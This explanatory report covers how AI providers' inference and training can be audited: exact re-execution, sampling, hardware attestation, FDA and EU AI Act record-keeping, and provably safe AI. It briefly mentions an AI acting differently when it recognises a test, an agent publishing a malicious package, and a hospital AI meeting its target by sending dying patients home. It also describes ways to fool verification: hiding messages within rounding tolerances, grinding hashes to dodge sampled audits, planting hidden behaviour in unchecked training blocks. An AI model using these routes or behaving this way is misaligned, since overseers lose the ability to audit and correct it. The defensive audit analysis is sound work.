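AI chips split long sums into parts and then add the parts, and different chips do this differently. In another example by Badash and colleagues, two Nvidia chips multiplied the same short lists of numbers. An L40S returned 0, and an A100 returned the correct answer, 0.0020.

Such differences are usually tiny, but a language model sometimes gives almost equal scores to two candidates for the next token. A rounding error can then change which one ranks first, which can change the rest of the answer.

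The order of addition can also change on a single machine. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the software splits the sums differently depending partly on the number of requests. A customer who sends the same question twice may get two different answers because the server was busier the second time.

### Can an auditor reproduce every bit?

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) tested whether these differences are random. Cankaya ran several families of models on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. Repeated runs matched in every bit when he kept the chip type, software, number format, number of requests and division of work between chips the same. Runs on separate chips of the same type also matched.

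The number of other requests in the batch often changed the results, but their content never did. While the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number had no effect either. Cankaya found one source of real randomness. An optional piece of software for some compressed models adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Switching to another version of that software removed the randomness.

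An auditor therefore needs to know the provider's exact set-up. Most of this stays fixed while a service is running, so the main extra entry in the log is the number of requests processed together at each step. Recording this number adds little overhead, and without it the auditor might not be able to tell a rounding difference from a changed model.

The auditor may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Badash and colleagues took a similar approach to matrix multiplication. They designed tests to find the order in which a chip adds numbers, how precisely it stores them and when it rounds. Their program then reproduced every multiplication of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in their tests, across three generations of chips and three number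 formats.

These results make exact checking much more plausible than it seemed when people treated the differences as noise, but they don't yet allow a complete audit of a commercial service. *Hawkeye* covers only matrix multiplication, and both programs imitate only Nvidia chips. An ordinary processor is also much slower than the chips it imitates, so an auditor could use it to settle a few disputed cases but not to check a large service.

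### What a tolerance lets through

Auditors who can't reproduce the exact conditions usually accept results that are close enough. TOPLOC, one method that does this, stores a compact summary of the model's intermediate values, which someone with the weights can later compare with a new run. This works well against crude substitutions, such as a much smaller model, because they change the values far more than rounding does.

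A provider who knows the tolerance can exploit it, though, by ignoring the parts of a text that barely affect the result. Song estimated how much computing this would save with a small model if the provider knew exactly which parts to skip. The saving was 12% to 15% for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. These are upper limits, since a real provider would have to work out what to skip. Customers would get nearly the same answers, but with less computing than they had paid for.

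Hidden messages are a more serious concern. Suppose the tolerance allows either of two tokens at one position in every 20. Someone who controls the server could hide 50 bits in a 1,000-token answer by choosing between them, and about 6 MB in a million such answers. An auditor would see only differences that looked like ordinary rounding. Cankaya warns that a provider could also use the tolerance to hide changes to its software, or extra work run alongside the declared requests. Exact comparison removes the tolerance, so it matters most between parties who expect each other to cheat.

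### How many pieces to check

An auditor can check a provider's work by rerunning a random sample instead of all of it. If a share *s* of the pieces of work is false, and the auditor reruns *k* pieces chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For example, if the provider falsified 1% of the pieces and the auditor reruns 300, the chance of catching the provider is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

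| Share of work altered | Chance that 300 reruns find any | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Rerunning a sample of 300 pieces of work is almost as effective for 100 million pieces as for 100,000, so the share that needs rerunning shrinks as a service grows. But sampling can easily miss a single malicious answer, which may do far more harm than frequent cheating to save money.

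The provider also has to hand over a fixed record before it learns which pieces the auditor will choose. Song's system has no auditor, so a hash of the provider's record selects the sample. A dishonest provider could change an unimportant detail and recompute the hash until the sample missed the false pieces. To make this practically impossible even after an enormous number of attempts, Song's system needs 105 samples from each of three kinds of work to catch a provider who falsified half of any one kind. With a live auditor and a single attempt, five samples would give a 97% chance of catching the same provider.

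At that setting, a provider who falsified slightly less than half could pass every time. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples of each kind and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has tested the full method only on small models, but the method checks the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran.

These calculations assume that the record lists all the work. An auditor who samples from the list cannot find a secret job that the provider left out. Boeing's inspectors had the same problem with the missing removal record. An auditor could compare the list with an independent measure of what the chips did. If 1,000 chips ran for a day and the listed work accounts for only 900 of them, the provider has to explain the other 100. Cankaya mentions growing interest in devices that monitor the network connections of such servers, which would make it harder to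 move undeclared work in or out.

### Checking how a model was trained

A proof that certain weights produced an answer doesn't show how the provider made those weights. Someone could have trained the model on forbidden data or given it a hidden flaw before committing to it.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers normally save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. In principle, an auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the next steps with the recorded data and settings, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. A developer who has to hand over a hash of each checkpoint when it is saved cannot easily invent a different history later.

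*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check a provider's fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps. The provider stores the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and secure hardware at the provider's site runs them again. The customer learns whether the results match but never sees the weights.

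Suppose a model has 32 layers and the fine-tuning takes 3,000 steps. Dividing the work into blocks of four layers and three steps gives 8,000 blocks. Rerunning 300 of them repeats less than 4% of the work and has about a 95% chance of exposing a provider who altered 80. If the provider altered only one block, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, the chance is less than 4%.

Storage can be expensive. The provider in this example would save the model's state 1,000 times. If each copy took 70 GB, the copies would take up 70 TB in total. Longer blocks would need fewer copies, but each check would take more computation and memory.

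Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on several open models and report that it slowed training only slightly. But AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences, and Badash and colleagues warn that such differences can build up during training and lead to different weights. A provider might exploit the accepted differences in every block to push the model in a chosen direction. AFTUNE also covers only fine-tuning, which normally takes far less computation than training a large model from scratch.

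Cryptographic proofs of training are at an earlier stage. Jin and colleagues cite one system that works only for a method that trains a small fraction of the weights, because proving the training of the rest would take too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient zero-knowledge proof of training for language models. For now, a government verifying the whole training of a frontier model would have to rely mostly on inspections, the developer's records and repeated samples of the work. None of these methods could rule out an undeclared training run elsewhere.

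### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can run software in a protected area that is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with the chip's secret key. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the published one. This is called attestation. The processor runs the computation only once, so the provider avoids the long proving step, and the customer doesn't need the weights.

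Companies can already use attestation. H100 chips support it, according to noze. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using similar technology so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read customers' encrypted data. The company also sees the technology as a way to protect its models' weights.

The method's weakness is that the customer has to trust the chip. According to Song, that means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys and built-in software, and the chip's resistance to indirect spying, such as measuring its power use. An attacker who extracts a key can sign false reports that look genuine. The H100's protection also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and a provider that wanted to cheat would usually have the chip in its own building.

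The importance of physical tampering with chips depends on who is checking whom. A company that buys AI services mainly needs to know that its supplier isn't substituting a cheaper model, and few suppliers would take chips apart to save money. Attestation is probably the most practical choice for such a company. A government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty should expect the rival to tamper with its chips, and would have better reason to pay for proofs or exact re-execution.

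Large models are also hard to run inside a protected area, because they need many chips and may need more memory than the area has. AFTUNE runs the model on ordinary chips and uses the protected area only to recheck small blocks. This allows re-execution without giving the weights to an outsider, but the customer still has to trust the hardware.

An attestation also covers only what the processor hashes. If the software loads its system prompt from a separate file after it starts, someone can change the prompt without changing the hash. The unapproved edits to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025 would have passed such a check unless xAI had included the prompt in the hash.

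## Record-keeping rules for medicines, medical devices and AI

The AI companies described so far largely decided for themselves what to record and whom to show it to. Drug makers have had less choice since 1997, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11 (Part 11), a rule on electronic records. The European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties for some AI systems, but the EU postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to start.

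### Audit trails in drug factories

Before a drug maker sells a batch of medicine, its laboratory tests samples. If the results are stored on a computer, someone could change a failing result to a passing one without leaving a visible mark. *Controls for closed systems*, the main section of Part 11 in the eCFR, therefore requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail. The trail must record the date and time each time a person creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. The firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA staff read and copy it.

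As an invented example, suppose each tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the dose on the label.

| Time | User | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | analyst-07 | Entered a result | 93.8% |
| 10:52 | analyst-07 | Changed the result | 95.2%, previously 93.8% |
| 11:30 | reviewer-02 | Approved the result | 95.2% |

An ordinary database might hold only the 95.2%. Here the reviewer can see that the analyst replaced a failing result with a passing one 38 minutes later, and can ask why. The analyst may have had a good reason, such as correcting a typing error, but Part 11 does not explicitly require them to record it.

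Some of the rule's controls are preventive. The software must enforce the correct order of steps where appropriate, and it must check that each person is authorized to do what they are attempting. A laboratory could use these controls to block the release of a batch until a second person has reviewed every changed result.

### What inspectors check and how firms fail

FDA inspectors can compare the results a firm reported with the audit trail and the original data on its instruments. Under the agency's 2018 guidance on data integrity, each person who can change records should have their own login, and whoever can alter the system's files and settings should not also be responsible for the contents of the records. Anyone reviewing a result should also review its audit trail.

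Firms can fail each of these checks even with good software. If several analysts share a login, the audit trail can't show which of them changed a result, the same problem OpenAI had with its agents. An analyst with administrator rights may be able to switch the trail off. If reviewers read only the final results, the trail won't help until an inspector examines it.

A firm can also mislead without altering any record, by testing a batch repeatedly and reporting only the test that passed. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". If a bad batch has a one-in-ten chance of passing any single test, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten. The audit trail can reveal this practice only if it includes the other nine tests, even if the analyst labelled them as trial runs.

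The FDA does not enforce all of Part 11. In 2003 it announced that it would use discretion in enforcing some requirements, including some on audit trails, while continuing to enforce the underlying rules on how firms make and test medicines.

Europe's counterpart is Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. Under the 2011 version, firms should consider, based on a risk assessment, whether to keep an audit trail. They should also document the reason for changing or deleting important data and review the trail regularly. The European Commission consulted on a much longer draft from July to October 2025. That draft would require firms to keep the trail switched on and prevent users from editing it. A companion draft, Annex 22, would keep generative AI out of critical manufacturing tasks and allow only models that stay fixed during use. The 2011 text applies until a revised version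 takes effect.

### Approving changes to an AI device in advance

Keeping a model unchanged is a simple way to control it, but it also prevents improvements. A program that reads X-rays may get better if its maker retrains it on images from more hospitals. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that could improve several times a year.

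In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that the maker submits with the device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can install any update that follows it without another submission.

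Suppose a program flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if each updated version detects at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed test set and correctly clears at least 90% of the other images.

| Proposed update | Collapsed lungs found | Other images cleared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on two new scanners | 470 of 500 (94%) | 1,380 of 1,500 (92%) | The maker may install it |
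| Retrained to miss fewer cases | 485 of 500 (97%) | 1,275 of 1,500 (85%) | It fails the plan's test |
| Also flags broken ribs | Not relevant | Not relevant | It is outside the plan and needs FDA review |

The second update finds 15 more collapsed lungs than the first but also raises 105 more false alarms. Some hospitals might prefer it, but the maker agreed to the limits before it knew the results and can't relax them on its own.

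This makes the test record a condition of the change. But the maker could try twenty versions on the same test set and install the one that happened to pass, much as a laboratory can retest a bad batch until it passes. A good plan would require the maker to record every attempt and to replace the test images from time to time. Such plans also cover only changes that somebody foresaw, so they suit a device with one job better than a general-purpose agent.

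### The AI Act's record duties

The EU AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the sensitive uses that make up the first group, including recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control. The second group is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as some medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys software to assess loan applicants.

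| Article | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The provider writes technical documentation before selling the system and keeps it up to date | From before the first sale |
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | The provider keeps the documentation available to authorities | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls | At least six months |
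| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs | At least six months |

The duties in Articles 18 and 19 appear in the 2024 text of the Act in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the length of time deployers must keep records. Providers must also have procedures for managing changes and give authorities access to their logs on a reasoned request.

According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks this year's amendments on the text, Article 12 requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to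 a match, and which people verified the result.

Unlike Part 11, Article 12 does not require the log to show who approved a change, or to preserve an earlier entry when someone edits it. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour, but the person with the most reason to edit a log after an accident may work for the provider.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, in transcripts it had chosen to keep. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost that evidence, though it would still have the documentation of how the system was supposed to work, which is kept for ten years.

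### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 43 requires a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and the change either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

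A provider can therefore describe future changes in its first assessment, as a device maker can in the United States. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 expressly exempts these changes from a new assessment. The provider must also list them in its instructions to deployers.

Unplanned changes are harder to classify. Suppose a company adds a sentence to the system prompt of its recruitment software that tells the model to prefer applicants without career gaps. The software still ranks applicants, so its purpose is the same. But the new sentence could disadvantage people who took time off to raise children, and the provider would have to decide whether this affects compliance. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to review the decision.

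Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each reduce accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point would reduce it by five points in total, though the provider might reasonably consider each one minor. Detecting this requires comparing the current system with the one originally assessed, which requires a record of every change, not just the substantial ones.

### When the duties begin

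The logging duty for the sensitive uses was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July and postponed it. Some companies that sell compliance software wrongly state that the duty began in August 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
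| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers all five articles in the earlier table. It does not explicitly include the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but it does include the rules that define high-risk systems and require providers to have them assessed. Few systems would therefore need a new assessment until the new dates.

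If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, these duties apply only once the provider significantly changes the system's design. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

It may be hard to check whether a provider still qualifies for this exemption. To show that it no longer does, an authority needs evidence that the design changed, but the Act does not require a provider to keep the logs and change records that would supply this evidence while the exemption applies. Providers also have a reason to release systems before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

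The duties for medical devices may still change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give at least as much protection as the AI Act, and it may then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including those on logs and documentation.

### The missing standards

The EU said it delayed the rules because the supporting standards, other guidance and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. A harmonised standard turns a general duty into technical instructions. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law.

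According to Cobalt, the standards were still in development when the EU postponed the deadlines. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them. Under the amended Act, the Commission must also request further standards that would help product makers comply with both the AI Act and the safety laws covering their products.

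Until a standard exists, each provider has to decide which events are "relevant for" identifying risks. One recruitment company might log every ranking with the model version and prompt that produced it, while another logs only crashes. The UN's rules for automated cars avoid this by listing the events a car must record.

### What a sufficient record would hold

Ojewale and colleagues give a more detailed answer in their audit trail design for language models. Each log entry records the time of an event, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Software writes most entries, for example when training starts, an evaluation finishes, a new version goes live or someone changes the prompt.

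People add three more kinds of event to the same log: approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A waiver allows a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation is complete, and is unrelated to hardware attestation reports. Each entry records who is responsible for the decision, the reasons, any conditions and the supporting documents.

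One of their scenarios concerns NoteAssist, a fictional program that drafts doctors' notes and suggests follow-up care. Months after its introduction, a hospital group's safety office notices that some patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up. In many of these cases, the doctor had used NoteAssist. The log might read as follows, with invented dates and details.

| Date | Event | Details |
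|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Evaluation | Version 1.2 omits needed follow-up in 2% of test notes |
| 10 February | Approval | Clinical committee allows version 1.2, if doctors check every draft |
| 12 February | Deployment | Version 1.2 goes live at 4 clinics |
| 20 April | Configuration change | Engineer installs a shorter template for follow-up plans |
| 4 May | Waiver | Medical director allows expansion before a new evaluation, which is due by 1 June |
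| 6 May | Rollout change | Version 1.2 goes live at 16 more clinics |
| 9 July | Incident | Safety office reports delayed follow-up |

The model version never changed, so a record of versions alone would have shown no changes since February. The full log shows that nobody approved the new template or evaluated the program after the engineer installed it. The waiver ran out on 1 June, but the expansion continued.

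Investigators can also use the log to avoid misreading the numbers. Suppose they find 6 delays among 6,000 notes written before the template change, and 56 among 28,000 written after it. The number of delays rose more than ninefold, but NoteAssist was also writing far more notes, so the rate only doubled, from 1 to 2 per 1,000. The template change may not have caused even that increase, because the new clinics may always have been slower to arrange follow-up. The investigators could compare rates at the four original clinics before and after 20 April, and would then need to read some of the patients' charts.

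Software can also act on waivers that are recorded as events. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that for high-risk systems the log could require an approval before any deployment. Similarly, on 1 June, more than five weeks before the safety office raised the alarm, the hospital's software could have warned the medical director that the evaluation was missing, or withdrawn NoteAssist from the new clinics until someone supplied it.

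### Do logs endanger privacy?

Checking whether NoteAssist left out a follow-up appointment requires keeping a log of the medical notes it wrote. A complete log of an AI system can become a second copy of its users' most private information, which hackers can steal and curious staff can read. It can also be used to monitor employees. For example, a record of how often each doctor edits a draft is useful for safety, but a manager could use it to rank doctors by speed.

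Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about an exchange instead of its text wherever possible. The main log would hold a hash of each request and answer, and point to the full text in a separate store with stricter access. The system would also log each time someone reads or exports the evidence.

If a log contains the plain hash of a six-digit patient number, anyone with a copy of the log can recover the number by hashing all million possible numbers and comparing the results, which takes a computer about a second. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

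Splitting the log reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the full notes still exist somewhere. Deleting them early protects patients from a leak but may destroy proof that the program harmed them. The AI Act leaves part of this conflict to other laws, since data protection law can override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. The argument for logging medical notes is fairly strong, because hospitals already have to store and protect such records. It is weaker for a chatbot to which people confide things they have told nobody else. In that case, a short retention period with an exception for reported incidents may be the better compromise.

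### Independent audits

NoteAssist's log and the AI Act's documentation don't help outsiders who never see them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, starting in 2028. METR's access to Anthropic, by contrast, depends on the company's invitation.

A yearly audit is too slow to catch an incident like OpenAI's, in which the break-in came seven weeks after the first warning. It could still reveal the weaknesses behind such an incident, such as many agents sharing one login or the lack of a register connecting different teams' alerts. How much auditors find will depend on whether they can choose the records themselves or must rely on the company's selection, as California's regulators did with Cruise.

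After a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities in 13 countries set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They include auditability and traceable identity, which would let people link an action to the agent behind it. The principles are voluntary, and the contributors acknowledged that some have much more mature evidence and tools behind them than others.

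### Do the rules only produce paperwork?

Companies complain that such rules make them write documents that nobody learns from. The earlier cases partly support this complaint. Boeing's instruction on removals grew to more than 50 pages and became harder to follow. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the required annual certification of the firm's controls five months before those controls failed. The European Union itself concluded that the AI Act's compliance burden was heavier than expected, largely because the standards were late.

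Some of this year's amendments cut paperwork. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the EU has now extended this option to somewhat larger companies. The Commission also gave up its power to impose a single template for monitoring plans, and will publish a voluntary one by September 2027. This gives companies more freedom, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

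The objection applies much better to documents that describe a system than to records the system needs to run. A company can file a long risk assessment and carry on as before. But it can't ignore a missing approval if the software won't install an update without one, or a failed test if its agreement with the FDA then prohibits the update. Regulators could require fewer descriptive documents and insist on the records that systems need to run.

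An auditor could also test the records by picking a past date at random and giving the company one day to show which model was running, what instructions it had, who had approved them and what the system did for one particular customer. A few such tests would take less effort than reading a thousand pages of documentation, and the company would find out what was missing from its records before it needed them for a real investigation.

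## The proposal to run only AI systems proved safe

Auditors examine systems that companies have already built and usually put into use. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Tegmark and AI researcher Omohundro propose stopping unsafe systems earlier, by having powerful computers run an AI system only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it stays within limits set by people. Such a proof would show what a system can never do, whereas FlashProve can show which model produced an answer.

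### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. One common specification is that the program never reads outside an array, a list of values stored side by side in memory. Reading past the end can crash the program or expose data stored next to the array, such as a password.

Suppose a program adds up a list of *n* numbers, stored in positions 0 to *n* − 1:

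1. Set a counter, *i*, to 0.
2. If *i* is less than *n*, go to step 3. Otherwise, stop.
3. Read the number in position *i* and add it to the total.
4. Add 1 to *i* and go back to step 2.

The proof has to show that *i* is between 0 and *n* − 1 whenever the program reaches step 3. The counter starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. The program goes from step 2 to step 3 only if *i* is less than *n*. Every read is therefore inside the list, whatever the list's length.

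If a programmer had written "less than or equal to *n*" in step 2, the proof would fail, because the program would also read position *n*, one place past the end. A test could easily miss this mistake, because the total would still be correct if that place in memory happened to contain a zero.

The proof does not show that the total is right. A program that read the list properly and always answered 7 would meet the same specification. The proof also assumes that the counter *i* can keep growing. This is true of ordinary whole numbers, but a computer might store *i* as an 8-bit number, which runs from −128 to 127. Adding 1 to 127 would then typically give −128, and with a list of 200 numbers the program would try to read position −128.

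A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. The checker can be very small, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite one with 300 lines of code. People who trust the checker do not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if the author was a deceptive AI system.

### The argument for requiring proof

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI would write the program and its proof. People would write the specification with AI's help, and AI would not write the checker. Secure chips would check a program's proof before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. Other dangerous equipment would have similar locks. Someone trying to make a virus with AI would need a design program, chips to run it and a DNA synthesis machine, and each would require its own proof of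 safety.

They call this the only path that guarantees control of AI more capable than people. They accept that an unproved system might turn out to be safe, but think nobody could be confident of it beforehand. At its strongest, the argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system can find any flaw in its limits, and sooner or later the system or someone using it will exploit one.
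2. Testers can try only some of the things a system might do, so good results cannot rule out a flaw.
3. A proof covers every case in its mathematical description, and people can check it without trusting its author.
4. People can write a specification that excludes the harms they fear, and can describe the system and its surroundings accurately enough for the proof to hold in reality.
5. Developers can build powerful AI in a form that allows such proofs, at a bearable cost.
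6. Governments and chip makers can keep unproved AI off every powerful computer.

The proposal depends most on the fourth premise. Better tools could make proofs easier to produce, and an international agreement might control the chips. But if the specification leaves out a serious harm, a valid proof only creates false confidence. The first premise then counts against the proposal, because an AI system that could find any flaw could also find this omission.

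Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that an unproved system is unsafe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. This argument is correct, but it does not show that a system is unsafe when nobody has found a proof yet. A proof that went through every state of just one kilobyte of memory would have to cover 2^8,192 cases, a number with almost 2,500 digits. Shorter proofs often exist, as in the list example, but the theorem does not guarantee that there is one people or computers could ever find.

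### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro later made a broader proposal with 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. One of its examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

| Part | Purpose | In DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world | How a molecule's structure relates to disease |
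| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | No sequences that could help make pathogens or toxic substances |
| Verifier | Produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right | Shows that a sequence's risk is below a cautious limit |

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof, and it can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the world model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A system proved safe over *n* steps would stay safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. This lower bound is about 83% for a run of 1,880 actions, like the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and about 37% for 10,000 actions.

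Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it recognises a test. They cite bridges as a precedent, saying that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their call for theory more than formal proof, since engineers made bridges safer without a machine-checked proof for each one.

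Their claim is also more modest than the 2023 claim. They say there may be other ways to get strong guarantees, and they want developers to use testing and other methods alongside proofs. The verifier can also check a system's individual outputs as it runs, so the system could be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that each output passes the check before it has any effect.

### How much cheaper proofs have become

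For decades, the work that proofs required was a good reason to doubt the fifth premise. The best-known example is the verification of seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because a language model can try again whenever the checker rejects its proof. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. That would also help with the problem of reviewers who approve agents' changes out of habit.

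Formal proofs have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, although mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Then, on 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

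The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that the compiled programs met them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the result.

| | What Claude proved | What remains unproved |
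|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 test entry points, where the tests feed data into the 123 libraries | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs | Every input smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Behaviour | The program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Whether its output is correct |
| Computer | A mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip, running one thread | The physical chip, other types of chip and programs with several threads |

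Even with these limits, the proofs cover every possible input below 64 MB. Testing cannot do this, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, and that the proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000. Nobody will read them, so trust in them depends on the checker and the specifications. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. In a separate part of the project, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard. This result is stronger because it covers what the program produces and not just whether it crashes.

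A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering everything that one complete Linux program does on an x86 chip. Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips.

The fifth premise is now much more plausible for ordinary software. But none of these proofs concerns the behaviour of an AI model.

### Who can define harm?

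It is easy to specify that a program must not read outside an array. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the person who receives it and on facts the chatbot may not know. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

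A measurable substitute can make things worse. Suppose a hospital's AI system has to keep deaths on the wards below a certain number. It could do this by sending dying patients home. A specification for a powerful AI system has to be very accurate, because the system may satisfy its wording in ways its writers never imagined.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also need a definition of what the system should aim for. This reply is only partly convincing, because a person watching a system can object to a harm that nobody defined in advance, while a proof checker only checks a proof against the definition it was given.

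Their better reply is to start with limits that people can define. Examples include a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with these before trying to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

Specifications cause trouble even for ordinary software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a mathematical description of the company's software for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company specialises in formal verification, welcome the result but point out that it does not show that the software is correct. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

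### Models leave things out

A proof can also fail in practice because its description of the world is wrong, as with the assumption about the counter in the list example. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a version of zlib with a machine-checked proof and found a memory error. The error was in the Lean runtime, supporting software that the program needs to run and that the proof did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

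An AI system that deals with people and markets needs a far larger model than a compression program does. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a real system safe, partly because a later change in physics might make the proof irrelevant. Physics seems a smaller problem than human behavior, because current physical theories are very accurate for ordinary machines, while no comparable theory predicts how people will respond to an email.

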